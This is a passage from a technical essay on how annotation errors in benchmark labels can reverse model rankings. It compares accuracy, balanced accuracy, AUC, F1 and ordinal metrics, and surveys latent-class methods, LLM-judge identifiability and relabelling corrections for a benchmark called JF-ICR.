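Only balanced accuracy keeps A in front. (Kappa reverses here too.)

The reason for the reversal in exact accuracy is a change of weights. If class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the items and annotators flip a share $f_k$ of its labels, two-class accuracy becomes

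$$\text{Acc}_{\text{recorded}}=\sum_k p_k\,\big[f_k+(1-2f_k)\,R_k\big]$$

Flipping 30% of the labels in class 0 cuts the weight of its recall to 40% of what it should be, and A is strong on class 0. A already loses its lead once annotators mislabel more than one in twelve true 0s.

Toner and Storkey found a large effect of this kind with decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an item. They trained trees of increasing depth on data with artificial annotation errors, added at a rate of 42%, that always turned one class into one particular other class. The depth with the highest recorded accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below that of the depth with the highest true accuracy. A 42% error rate is far higher than anyone would expect in a curated benchmark, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about JF-ICR.

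### Why balanced accuracy and AUC keep the order

With two classes, a model that misses a true 0 must have predicted 1. Balanced accuracy keeps the order because of this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the items recorded as 1 that are truly 0, and $\beta$ the share of the items recorded as 0 that are truly 1. The recorded recalls are mixtures:

$$\tilde R_1=(1-\alpha)R_1+\alpha(1-R_0)=R_1-\alpha\,(R_0+R_1-1)$$

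$$\tilde R_0=(1-\beta)R_0+\beta(1-R_1)=R_0-\beta\,(R_0+R_1-1)$$

Each recall falls by a multiple of the same quantity, $R_0+R_1-1$, and that quantity depends on the model only through its balanced accuracy. Averaging the two lines gives

$$\text{BA}_{\text{recorded}}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{BA}_{\text{true}}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relation for the balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. The relation requires independent errors and $\alpha+\beta<1$, which means that true 1s are more common among items recorded as 1 than among items recorded as 0. In the example, 150 of the 650 items recorded as 1 are truly 0, so $\alpha$ is 0.231 and $\beta$ is 0. Balanced accuracy on the recorded labels is therefore 0.769 times the true value plus 0.115, which turns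 0.800 and 0.775 into the 0.731 and 0.712 in the table.

The same linear formula holds for AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For models that give each item a score, AUC is the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting one half. If we draw one item from each recorded class, both labels are right with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$, and the comparison is between a true positive and a true negative, as intended. Both labels are wrong with probability $\alpha\beta$, and the comparison is reversed. Otherwise, the two items truly belong to the same class and either is equally likely to score higher, so the draw contributes one half for any model. Adding these cases gives the formula for balanced accuracy, with AUC in its place.

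This last step depends on counting wins and losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that a penalty such as the logistic loss can break the linear relationship. The logistic loss also depends on how far apart the two scores are, so the contribution of same-class pairs varies from model to model. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) illustrates the difference with 100 simulated scoring rules of varying quality and 10% label noise. The AUC values fell on a line. The values for mean average precision, a common measure for search results, did not quite fall on a line, but their order was close to the true one.

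Ranking models this way preserves their order by balanced accuracy. In the example, this is also their order by exact accuracy, but only because the two classes are equally common. On an unbalanced benchmark, the higher-ranked model may not give more right answers. The gaps between models also shrink, here from 0.025 to 0.019. If $\alpha+\beta$ were 0.8, a gap would shrink to a fifth of its size, and an evaluator would need about 25 times as many items to distinguish it from sampling error.

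Menon and colleagues show that, among all weighted sums of the false-positive and false-negative rates, only those with equal weights keep a straight-line relation for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Other metrics can keep models in the right order when the label errors have a special form, as exact accuracy does when annotators flip both classes at the same rate.

### F-measures and more than two classes

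F1 can put models in the wrong order even with two classes and independent errors. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 items are truly positive. Model C finds 180 of them with 20 false alarms, so its F1 on the positive class is 2 × 180/(200 + 300) = 0.720. Model D finds 260 with 140 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.743. If annotators overlook 30% of the positives at random, the recorded F1 is 0.615 for C and 0.597 for D, which reverses the order. Every overlooked positive that a model finds is counted as a false alarm. Both models lose the same share of their precision, but because F1 is a harmonic mean, that loss lowers F1 more when precision was already low. In this example, the order reverses once annotators overlook more than one positive in six.

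The product of precision and recall does keep the models in the right order here, because recall stays the same and precision falls by the same 30% for both. Menon and colleagues mention this as a special case that holds when errors run in only one direction. They also find that choosing the best cut-off between positive and negative for the F-score requires knowing the error rates.

With three or more classes, balanced accuracy is also no longer guaranteed to rank models correctly. Consider 100 weak refusals, 100 neutral answers and 100 weak commitments. Annotators record 25 of the refusals as neutral, at random, and label everything else correctly. Two models classify all the neutral answers and commitments correctly. On the refusals, the first model gets 80 right and mistakes 20 for commitments, while the second gets 76 right and mistakes 24 for neutral answers. True balanced accuracy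 is 0.933 for the first model and 0.920 for the second, but the recorded values are 0.867 and 0.869, which reverses their order.

The second model gains because about 6 of the refusals it classified as neutral are also labeled "neutral". The kind of mistake matters with three classes because there is more than one way to be wrong about each item. On an ordinal scale, the direction of this bias is predictable. If annotators err mostly by one step, recorded scores will favor models that also err by one step over models that make fewer but larger errors. Some people may prefer the model with smaller errors anyway, but balanced accuracy isn't meant to reward smaller errors.

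How often this happens with realistic error rates on five classes is unsettled. The proofs by Menon and colleagues and by Charoenphakdee and colleagues concern two classes. So does *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* by Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), which restates that noisy labels don't change which classifier is best by balanced error or AUC. Zhang and Agarwal (2024), in *Multiclass Learning from Noisy Labels for Non-decomposable Performance Measures*, treat many classes and include micro-F1, which pools the counts of all classes before computing a single F1. But they build a correction for the noise into the training algorithm, so their work doesn't show that the uncorrected scores rank models properly. Macro-F1 is harder still, since it adds up a separate ratio for each class.

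### A perfect model still comes first

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) appears to support the use of exact accuracy. Chen, Ye and colleagues assume that label errors are independent and that the transition matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning that an item of any class is more likely to get its true label than any particular wrong one. They prove that a perfect classifier then has the highest possible recorded accuracy, $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the overall share of wrong labels, and that a classifier whose recorded accuracy approaches this maximum approaches perfection.

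The reversal example satisfies both assumptions, since 70% of the true 0s and all of the true 1s keep their labels. So the theorem and the reversal must be compatible. Rewriting recorded accuracy as a maximum minus a charge for each error shows how. With $q_{ij}$ as the share of items that a model predicts as $i$ and that are truly $j$,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{recorded}}=(1-\varepsilon)-\sum_{j}\sum_{i\neq j}q_{ij}\,(T_{jj}-T_{ij})$$

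Diagonal dominance makes every penalty $T_{jj}-T_{ij}$ positive, so a model without errors loses no points and ranks first, which is the theorem. But the penalties can differ. In the example, a model loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for an error on a true 0 and a full point for an error on a true 1. A made 50 errors on true 0s and 150 on true 1s, so it loses 170 points. B made 200 errors on true 0s and 25 on true 1s, so it loses 105 points, although it made more errors in total.

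The theorem also bounds a model's true error rate, which is at most the model's shortfall from the maximum score divided by the smallest penalty for an error. In the example the maximum is 0.85, so A's true error rate is at most 0.17/0.4 = 0.425 and B's is at most 0.2625. Since no penalty exceeds one point, the rates are also at least 0.17 and 0.105. True accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.83 for A and from about 0.74 to 0.895 for B. These ranges overlap, so the recorded order doesn't establish which model is more accurate. The ranges would be narrower for models close to the maximum. The best of the four models on JF-ICR has a recorded accuracy of 0.617, while a perfect model would score 0.95 if 5% of the labels were wrong, so the theorem is of little use there.

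Chen and colleagues' broader conclusion that a noisy validation set (held-out data for choosing between models) is reliable goes too far as a general statement, but there is decent evidence for a narrower version. Toner and Storkey used accuracy on held-out data with noisy labels to decide when to stop training a network, in 60 combinations of dataset and training loss. In 93% of the combinations, the network did as well on clean test labels, within the margin of error, as one stopped using clean labels.

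Their explanation fits the penalty formula. If one model makes fewer errors of every kind than another, it receives a lower penalty under any diagonally dominant matrix, so the order is preserved. In the networks they examined, all kinds of error fell together during training and later rose together, so successive versions of one network tend to be ordered this way. Language models from different companies may not be, because one may hedge too much and another may find too many commitments.

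### How many wrong labels can reverse a ranking

So far the errors have been independent of the models. Toner and Storkey also work out what happens when some items are more error-prone than others. If the wrong labels still fall evenly on the other classes, the straight line gains one extra term, the covariance between an item's error rate and the model's chance of being right on it. This term lowers the score of a model that is good at the items annotators find hard.

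For instance, suppose that annotators mislabel 40% of the hardest tenth of the items in a five-class benchmark and label the rest correctly, so that 4% of all labels are wrong. Model A is right on 70% of the hard items and 62% of the easy ones, and model B on 30% and 65%. Model A is better, with a true accuracy of 0.628 against 0.615. But on the hard items a correct answer scores only 0.6 on average and a wrong one scores 0.1, so the measured accuracies are 0.603 for A and 0.610 for B, which puts the models in the wrong order.

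If the auditor assumes nothing about where the errors fall, the worst case is easy to count. Take an item on which model A matches the recorded label and model B doesn't. It adds one to A's lead. If the label is wrong and B's answer is the true one, the item should have added one to B's side instead, so correcting it moves the gap by two. No single label can do more. An item on which both models gave the same answer can't move the gap at all. A lead of $g$ items therefore survives any $g/2$ wrong labels, at worst as a tie, and the number needed to reverse it is

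$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{2}\right\rfloor+1$$

The widest gap in exact accuracy among the four models on JF-ICR is 0.075, or 19 of the 253 items. Ten wrong labels could turn this lead of 19 into a deficit of one, because correcting a label can shift the gap by two items. This requires ten items on which the leader is marked right and the other model wrong, and a lead of 19 guarantees at least 19. Fewer wrong labels could reverse the other gaps. The three gaps between neighbours in the ranking add up to 19 items, so at least one is 6 items or fewer, and four wrong labels at most would be enough to reverse it.

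Ten labels are 4% of the benchmark, and the only published evidence on whether that many errors is realistic is the rate at which the two annotators disagreed. They disagreed on about 7.4% of items, if the kappa from the 94-item version also holds for the 253 items. If both annotators err equally often and independently of each other, nearly every disagreement means that exactly one of them was wrong, so each has an error rate of a little under 4%, or about ten wrong labels in 253. This is the rate before adjudication, which may have removed most of these errors but not any that both annotators made. The error rate in the final labels could therefore be higher or lower than 4%, which is only a rough estimate.

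Ten wrong labels in random places would barely change the gap between the models. Under the straight-line formula, errors on 4% of the items shrink a gap by about 5%, so a true lead of 20 would be recorded as 19. To reverse that lead, all ten errors would have to fall on items where the leader repeated the annotators' error and the other model answered correctly. That pattern is extreme, but milder versions are quite possible, and studies that relabel benchmarks can measure how far real errors depart from independence. An auditor can also narrow the worst case without new labels by assuming that wrong labels are only one step from the correct ones. Then an item can move the gap by two only if the trailing model's answer is next to the recorded label. Anyone with both models' predictions can count these items, and experts could relabel just those. The count leaves out sampling error, which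 requires the separate significance tests that Chang and colleagues ran.

In the worst case, far fewer wrong labels can change the order of models under balanced accuracy than under exact accuracy. One wrong label among JF-ICR's two strong refusals can move a model's balanced accuracy by about 0.1. If two models each find a different one of these refusals, the wrong label moves their scores in opposite directions and changes the gap by about 0.2. One label can change a gap in exact accuracy by at most 0.008. Balanced accuracy thus has the best protection against independent errors in two classes, but it is among the metrics most exposed to a single wrong label in a small class.

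### When the order depends on the spacing of categories

Even perfect labels don't guarantee a single order of the models. Suppose two models label 100 items on an ordinal scale. One makes 30 one-step errors, and the other makes 12 two-step errors.

| Metric | 30 one-step errors | 12 two-step errors | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 0.70 | 0.88 | Two-step |
| Mean absolute error | 0.30 | 0.24 | Two-step |
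| Within-one accuracy | 1.00 | 0.88 | One-step |
| Mean squared error | 0.30 | 0.48 | One-step |

Even with correct labels and an unlimited sample, the order of the two models depends on how heavily the metric penalizes a two-step error relative to a one-step error. The model with 30 small errors ranks higher if this ratio is above 2.5, and the other model ranks higher if it is below. The ratio is 2 for absolute error and 4 for squared error, so the two metrics rank the models in opposite orders. Linear and quadratic weighted kappa differ in the same way.

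Absolute error can still put models in the wrong order, because it treats the steps as equally long. Suppose that the 30 small errors all confuse neutral answers with weak commitments, and the 12 large ones all confuse weak refusals with weak commitments. If the step from refusal to neutral is more than 1.5 times as long as the step from neutral to commitment, the model with 30 small errors has the lower absolute error once the step lengths are counted. An investor might well see the steps that way, because a neutral answer and a weak commitment are both compatible with a dividend rise and a refusal isn't. We can't tell from the data whether the investor is right.

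If one model has fewer crossings than another at every boundary between neighbouring categories, it has the lower total absolute error for any spacing. A crossing is an item whose prediction and label are on opposite sides of a boundary. The result holds because total absolute error is the sum, over all boundaries, of the number of crossings times the distance between the two categories. In the example, the model with small errors has 30 crossings between neutral and commitment and none between refusal and neutral, while the other model has 12 at each boundary. Neither model has fewer crossings at both boundaries, so their order depends on the spacing.

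Economists have argued over the same problem in survey data. People report their happiness in a few ordered categories, such as not too happy, pretty happy and very happy, and researchers compare group averages. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, conclude that such data identify which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions so strong that real data will probably never meet them.

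Which of two groups has the higher average happiness can depend on the values assigned to the answers, even when those values respect the answers' order. In one group, 10%, 70% and 20% of people choose the lowest, middle and highest answers, and in another, 30%, 40% and 30% do. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the first group has the higher average, at 2.1 against 2.0. With 1, 2 and 5, the second group has the higher average, at 2.6 against 2.5.

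The usual statistical model for such answers, the ordered probit, doesn't solve this. It assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that people choose an answer according to where they are on it. But the scale of happiness $x$ is arbitrary, and $e^{cx}$ with a positive $c$ ranks people in the same order. The mean of $e^{cx}$ is $e^{c\mu+c^2\sigma^2/2}$, so with a large enough $c$ the group with the larger variance always has the higher mean. Under $-e^{-cx}$, again with a large enough $c$, it has the lower mean. The order of the groups survives both transformations only if the variances are exactly equal. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research with transformations that they consider plausible.

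One reply is to compare medians, because the person in the middle stays in the middle however the scale is stretched. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that the old estimates therefore stand if researchers read them as statements about medians. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) makes the same proposal. It works for surveys because the statistical model supplies a fine-grained median for each group. It is much less useful for a benchmark. Both models in the 100-item example label most items correctly, so they tie with a median error of 0.

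Others accept that reversals are possible but ask how uneven the spacing must be to produce them. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results can be reversed if any order-preserving spacing is allowed, but only about 25% if the spacing must be plausible given their own experiments on how people use scales. They measure departure from even spacing as the standard deviation of the steps divided by its largest possible value, so 0 is an even scale and 1 is a scale with all its length in a single step.

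On JF-ICR's five-point scale, the closest-to-linear transformation that makes the step from refusal to neutral 1.5 times as long as the next step has a value of about 0.08 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of non-linearity. They describe transformations at 0.1 as fairly close to a straight line, so the order in the 100-item example is fragile by their standard too. However, their evidence about plausible spacing comes from people rating their own lives, and it would be a stretch to apply it to the distance between a hedge and a refusal in a Japanese earnings call.

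The problem also affects rankings in which a language model grades other models' answers on a numerical scale. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) warn in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that treating such grades as evenly spaced can invert estimated effects, and that collecting more grades doesn't help. Using data from MT-Bench, a set of conversations on which GPT-4 judged other systems, they fitted a model that lets the steps between grades differ in length. The model's ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one pair of systems in ten switched order. But the model also corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers and for systems from its own provider, so only an unknown part of that change is due to the spacing.

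## What repeated labels and trusted anchors add

If several people label the same items separately, their pattern of agreement gives information about their error rates, even without any true labels. Two people are usually too few to determine those rates. Hanada and Futami give an example with two annotators and two classes. Both annotators say yes on 31% of the items, both say no on another 31%, and they disagree on the rest. If the classes are equally common, each annotator errs equally often in both directions, and their errors are independent given the true label, then the annotators could be right 90% and 65% of the time, or 80% and 70%. Both pairs of accuracies give agreement on 62% of the items.

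Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two accuracies and $A_{12}$ for the agreement rate,

$$2A_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

One product can't determine two factors, but a third annotator adds two more products. Suppose the third agrees with the first on 70% of items and with the second on 57.5%. The three products are then 0.24, 0.40 and 0.15, so $(2p_1-1)^2 = 0.24\times0.40/0.15 = 0.64$ and $p_1$ is 0.9. The second and third annotators' accuracies are 0.65 and 0.75.

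With three annotators, the auditor no longer has to assume equal classes or symmetric errors. Let $C_{jk}$ be the covariance between the labels of annotators $j$ and $k$ (coded 0 and 1), and let $M$ be the average product of all three annotators' deviations from their own means. Hanada and Futami derive

$$\frac{M^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}}=\frac{1}{\mu(1-\mu)}-4$$

where $\mu$ is the share of true positives. Everything on the left is observable, so the equation yields $\mu$, apart from an ambiguity between $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. The error rates then follow from the covariances and from how often each annotator says yes.

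### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model for any number of classes. They had patient records in mind, where several observers may note the same fact and any of them may be wrong. Each rater $r$ has a transition matrix $T^{(r)}$, the true classes have unknown frequencies $\pi_c$, and the raters err independently given the true class. The probability of seeing the labels $k_1,\dots,k_R$ on one item is then

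$$P(k_1,\dots,k_R)=\sum_c \pi_c\prod_{r}T^{(r)}_{k_r c}$$

The EM algorithm fits this model by starting from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimating each rater's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each label is the true one for each item, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene call it slow but sure, though Hanada and Futami warn that a run of limited length may stop before reaching the best solution.

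Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of free proportions in the data gives a first indication of whether the data could determine the answer. With $K$ classes and $R$ raters, there are $(K-1)+RK(K-1)$ unknowns. The data provide $K^R-1$ free proportions, one for each combination of labels, minus one because they sum to 1.

| Classes | Raters | Unknowns | Observable proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
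| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 44 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 64 | 124 |

Two raters are too few in both cases, so having two scorers grade every exam essay doesn't by itself reveal either scorer's error rates. JF-ICR had two annotators and five classes, so even if their separate labels were released, there would be 44 unknowns and only 24 proportions to estimate them from.

A model can have more observable proportions than unknowns and still not be identified. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes an example, found by Leo Goodman, with three true classes and four raters who answer yes or no. It has 14 unknowns and 15 observable proportions, but the equations overlap, so the data the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions. Families of different error rates therefore lead to the same data.

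Allman and colleagues build on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal that does settle the matter for three raters. Write each rater's error rates as a table with one row per true class, and let $I_r$ be the largest number such that any $I_r$ rows of the table are linearly independent. If every class occurs and

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\;\ge\;2K+2$$

then the class frequencies and all three tables are identified, up to the names of the classes. With two classes the threshold is 6 and each table can contribute at most 2, so all three raters must give labels that depend on the truth. With five classes the threshold is 12 and the maximum is 15, which leaves some slack. Two raters with invertible tables are enough if the third at least treats no two classes exactly alike (5 + 5 + 2). If the third rater can't tell strong refusals from weak ones at all, two of that rater's rows are identical, the sum falls to 11, and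 the theorem guarantees nothing. If none of the raters can tell them apart, the data fix only the combined share of the two classes.

Allman and colleagues also show that, when there are enough raters and label categories, the unidentified cases make up a vanishingly small part of the possible error rates. They consider this good enough for data analysis. It is less reassuring for a small benchmark, because error rates close to an unidentified case are hard to estimate, and the theorem assumes that the auditor knows exactly how often each combination of labels occurs. Three raters on a five-point scale can produce 125 combinations, and JF-ICR has only 253 items from which to estimate those frequencies.

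### Two raters and two populations

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found a way to manage with two raters in 1980, while studying diagnostic tests. They apply both tests to two populations in which the condition is not equally common. Suppose two raters give these answers:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A says yes | 26% | 66% |
| Rater B says yes | 32% | 62% |
| Both say yes | 16% | 51% |

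There are six percentages and six unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of true positives in each population. A's rate of yes answers rises by 40 points from one population to the other and B's by 30, so B separates positives from negatives three quarters as well as A does. The raters' agreement beyond chance in each population supplies the remaining equations. If both raters do better than chance, the only solution is that A says yes to 90% of true positives and 10% of true negatives, B says yes to 80% and 20%, and the populations contain 20% and 70% true positives.

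The method requires each rater to have the same error rates in both populations, and it becomes unstable as the populations' shares of positives get closer. Hanada and Futami create the populations by splitting the items according to the probability that a model assigns to them. This requires no extra labels, but the items a model scores low may also be the ones that people find hard, in which case the error rates differ between the populations. The data can't reveal this problem, because there are six equations and six unknowns, which leaves no extra equation for testing the assumption. The same is true with five classes and two populations, where there are 48 equations and 48 unknowns.

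### Shared mistakes and swapped classes

Both methods assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 company answers are polite evasions, and that each annotator independently mistakes these for commitments 90% of the time but labels the other 900 answers correctly 90% of the time. The labels would look the same if the evasions were commitments and every annotator were right 90% of the time. The Dawid-Skene model would therefore estimate accuracy at 90%, when the true figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Adding more annotators with the same habit wouldn't correct the estimate, and a goodness-of-fit test wouldn't reveal the error, because the model fits the labels perfectly.

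Correlated errors are also a problem for using language models as extra raters on JF-ICR. Adding the four models that Chang and colleagues tested to the recorded label would give five raters, with 104 unknowns and 3,124 proportions. That is in principle enough to estimate the annotators' transition matrix without relabelling anything, but the models would have to err independently of the annotators and of each other. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) cites a measurement by Guneet Kohli in which nine language models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Medical statisticians have models that allow for correlated errors, but these can be weakly identified, and their estimates can depend on the form of correlation the analyst assumes.

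Hanada and Futami got more encouraging results when they tried their correction on photographs that had each been classified by three people, whose errors were not guaranteed to be independent. After they adjusted a model's probabilities to match the average human answer, its calibration error fell from 0.028 to 0.005 when measured against those answers, but rose when measured against the dataset's reference labels. The corrected estimate, which used error rates from a Dawid-Skene fit, also showed the rise. However, these annotators had less opportunity to share a misreading, because telling animals from vehicles is much easier than interpreting a hedged answer about dividends.

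Even if raters make independent errors, adding more raters doesn't rule out the possibility that they all nearly reversed the labels, because swapping the names of the true classes leaves the data unchanged. With five classes, there are 120 ways to assign the names. The auditor has to add an assumption, such as that one particular rater says yes more often to true positives than to true negatives. Without such an assumption, software can return the swapped solution.

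### Ranking models from judges' scores alone

Many benchmarks ask for free-form answers and use language models as judges to score them. Here, the true label is the score an answer deserves under the rubric. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask when the judges' scores can identify the ranking of the models without any trusted scores. They assume an unlimited number of answers and look at how often each judge gives each score to each model.

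Their main assumption, called strong constancy, is that a judge has the same error rates whichever model it is scoring. They also assume that a judge is less likely to give the lowest score to a better answer. With two score levels, one judge is then enough. If the judge passes a share $\theta_1$ of right answers and $\theta_0$ of wrong ones, a model that is right a share $\pi$ of the time passes at the rate

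$$\gamma=\theta_0+\pi\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

As with evenly spread label errors, all the models lie on one rising line, so ranking them by pass rate gives the correct order even if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$ are unknown.

A judge may favour its own answers, so Vossler and colleagues also consider a weaker version of the assumption, moderate constancy, which allows a judge to have different error rates on those answers. The ranking is still identified with two judges and at least four models. Two models that aren't judges serve as reference points. Each judge's scores place every other model relative to those two, and the relative position is the same for both judges, even if one is much harsher. Each judge can therefore be ranked using the other judge's scores.

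With three levels, the ranking is no longer identified in general. The frequencies of the scores 1, 2 and 3 sum to 1, so they correspond to a point in a triangle. A judge's score frequencies for answers that deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3 give three such points. These are the corners of a smaller triangle, and the point for every model the judge scores lies inside it. A model's position relative to these corners gives its true share of each score. If the corners are raised to heights 1, 2 and 3, the small triangle becomes a sloping surface. The height of this surface above a model's point is the model's average true score, which determines its rank.

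The auditor sees the models' points but not the corners. Many small triangles can enclose the same points, and their surfaces slope in different directions, so two models at nearly the same height under one triangle may change places under another. A hypothetical case with 100 answers from each of two models shows this in numbers:

| | Answers scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if the judge is accurate | Average if the judge is harsh |
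|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 36, 24, 40 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Model Y | 20, 60, 20 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

The harsh judge gives a 1 to one in five of the answers that deserve a 2 and makes no other mistakes. If this judge produced the scores, X truly has 30, 30 and 40 answers at the three levels, and Y has 5, 75 and 20. Correcting for the judge's error raises Y more because more of its answers deserve a 2. Each judge treats the two models alike, and both judges would produce identical scores, so we can't tell from the data which model is better.

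Vossler and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for three or more levels under either form of constancy, and that adding judges doesn't remove them. This is consistent with Kruskal's theorem, by which three raters are enough even with five classes, because the two results rest on different data and assumptions. Vossler and colleagues use only each judge's overall score frequencies for each model. Kruskal's theorem uses the joint table, which records how three judges scored the same answer, and requires that the judges err independently. With three levels and three judges whose tables are invertible, Kruskal's condition holds (3 + 3 + 3 ≥ 8). The theorem applies to each model separately, so constancy is unnecessary. Vossler and colleagues write that modelling the joint scores wouldn't change their results, which is right if the judges' errors may be related in any way, but not if they are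 independent.

### How much the assumptions matter in practice

The theorem shows only that some rankings can't be recovered. To find out which are fragile, Vossler and colleagues built a Bayesian model with one setting for how far judges depart from constancy and another for how good they are. They applied it to five benchmarks: GPQA and MMLU Pro (multiple-choice questions), Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), SummEval (news summaries) and MT-Bench (conversations). For the first three, they chose Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini as judges because both were imperfect.

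| Benchmark | Score levels | Correlation with the baseline ranking | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | above 0.95 | 0.556 | 0.889 |
| MMLU Pro | 2 | 0.77 | 0.474 | 1.000 |
| Omni-MATH | 3 | 0.86 | 0.368 | 0.737 |
| SummEval | 5 | above 0.95 | 0.729 | 0.917 |
| MT-Bench | 5 | above 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correlations compare the ranking under perfect constancy with the ranking under the largest departure that the researchers tried. They measure how stable the ranking is, not whether it is correct. Changing the assumed quality of the judges made almost no difference. The number of score levels does not reliably predict which benchmarks were fragile, since MMLU Pro has two and its ranking changed the most, while MT-Bench has five and its ranking hardly changed. With two levels, the theorem guarantees that the ranking is preserved only if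 constancy holds, and this test relaxed constancy. The spacing between models also matters, and they fall into clear tiers on MT-Bench but are close together on Omni-MATH.

Coverage is the share of models whose true rank lies inside the method's 95% interval. The bootstrap, which resamples the questions and accounts only for sampling error, produced intervals that contained the true ranks of 9 of the 19 models on MMLU Pro, while the Bayesian intervals contained all 19. The Bayesian intervals are wider by design, but on Omni-MATH they still missed 5 of 19. The "true" ranks there come from the same judges, who rescored the answers with a reference solution at hand, so any errors that persisted would count as truth. The ranking itself improved only slightly. Its correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.884 to 0.940 on MMLU Pro, but on GPQA the simple average did slightly better, at 0.922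 against 0.916.

These results also depend on the model's assumption that better answers tend to receive higher scores. When Vossler and colleagues replaced it with a looser one, the model swapped the right and wrong classes for MMLU Pro. It estimated that the judges passed 84% of wrong answers and 63% of right ones, and its ranking was nearly the reverse of the true one, with a correlation of −0.886.

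### Can an anchor's errors be measured?

Evaluators commonly check a panel of judges against an anchor, a separate set of trusted scores, often from people. This works if the anchor's errors are unrelated to the errors the judges share. Sunkavalli asks whether the data can test that condition.

In his model, a judge's score is the sum of the answer's quality, an error common to all judges, and an error of the judge's own. An anchor's score also contains the quality and some multiple of the common error, which is zero for a clean anchor. If the scores are continuous, two judges and two anchors are enough. Let $K$ be the covariance between two judges, $M_1$ and $M_2$ the covariances between the judges and each anchor, and $P$ the covariance between the anchors. The variance of quality is

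$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{KP-M_1M_2}{K+P-M_1-M_2}$$

For example, covariances of $K=1.8$, $M_1=1.0$, $M_2=1.4$ and $P=1.0$ give a quality variance of 1. Quality fully explains the first anchor's covariance with the judges, so that anchor is clean. Quality leaves 0.4 of the second anchor's covariance with the judges unexplained, so that anchor shares some of their error.

When every score is ordinal, this no longer works. A five-point score shows only which interval an answer falls into, so it determines the correlations between raters but not the size of anyone's errors. Sunkavalli constructs two situations with identical correlations between raters. The correlation between the first anchor's error and the judges' common error is 0.30 in one and 0.80 in the other. Adding more anchors doesn't help, because each has its own unknown scale, and knowing that one anchor is clean doesn't reveal whether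 another is. However, he finds that the error correlation is identified if at least three anchors have continuous scores, or if the analyst assumes that three or more ordinal anchors are equally reliable. The data can't confirm that assumption.

Trusting the wrong anchor can produce badly wrong estimates even with continuous scores. In simulations where the second anchor's true correlation with the judges' error was 0.5, a method that assumed the first anchor was clean estimated 0.502 when that assumption held. When the first anchor had a correlation of 0.6 with the judges' error, the estimate for the second fell to −0.002, which would pass it as clean.

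Sunkavalli's own method has yet to work on real data. It includes a test of whether its assumptions suit a panel, which checks whether every pair of judges has the same covariance. Both real panels he tried failed. The test result was 0.589 against a limit of 0.247 for three people rating 431 stories, and 0.175 against a limit of 0.064 for six language models rating 499 answers. He applied the method to the language models anyway, using artificial anchors whose correlations he had set near 0, 0.4 and 0.7. It returned 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The failed tests show that his statistical model is too simple for these panels. They don't weaken the negative result for ordinal scores, because a more flexible model would have more unknowns and could identify no more.

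### Relabelling a random subsample

Expert labels on a five-point scale are also an ordinal anchor, so the scores alone can't rule out that the experts share the models' misreadings. An auditor must justify trusting the experts by how they worked, for example with a clearer rubric, more time and no access to the recorded labels or the models' answers. Even a partial set of such labels is very useful.

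The auditor draws items at random and has the experts relabel them. Comparing the new labels with the recorded ones gives an estimate of the transition matrix, which the auditor can then use to correct every model's confusion matrix. This still assumes that label errors are independent of the models. A direct correction avoids the assumption. For each relabelled item, let $s_i$ be the model's mark against the recorded label (1 or 0) and $y_i$ its mark against the expert label. With $N$ items in the benchmark and $n$ in the random subsample $S$,

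$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-s_i)$$

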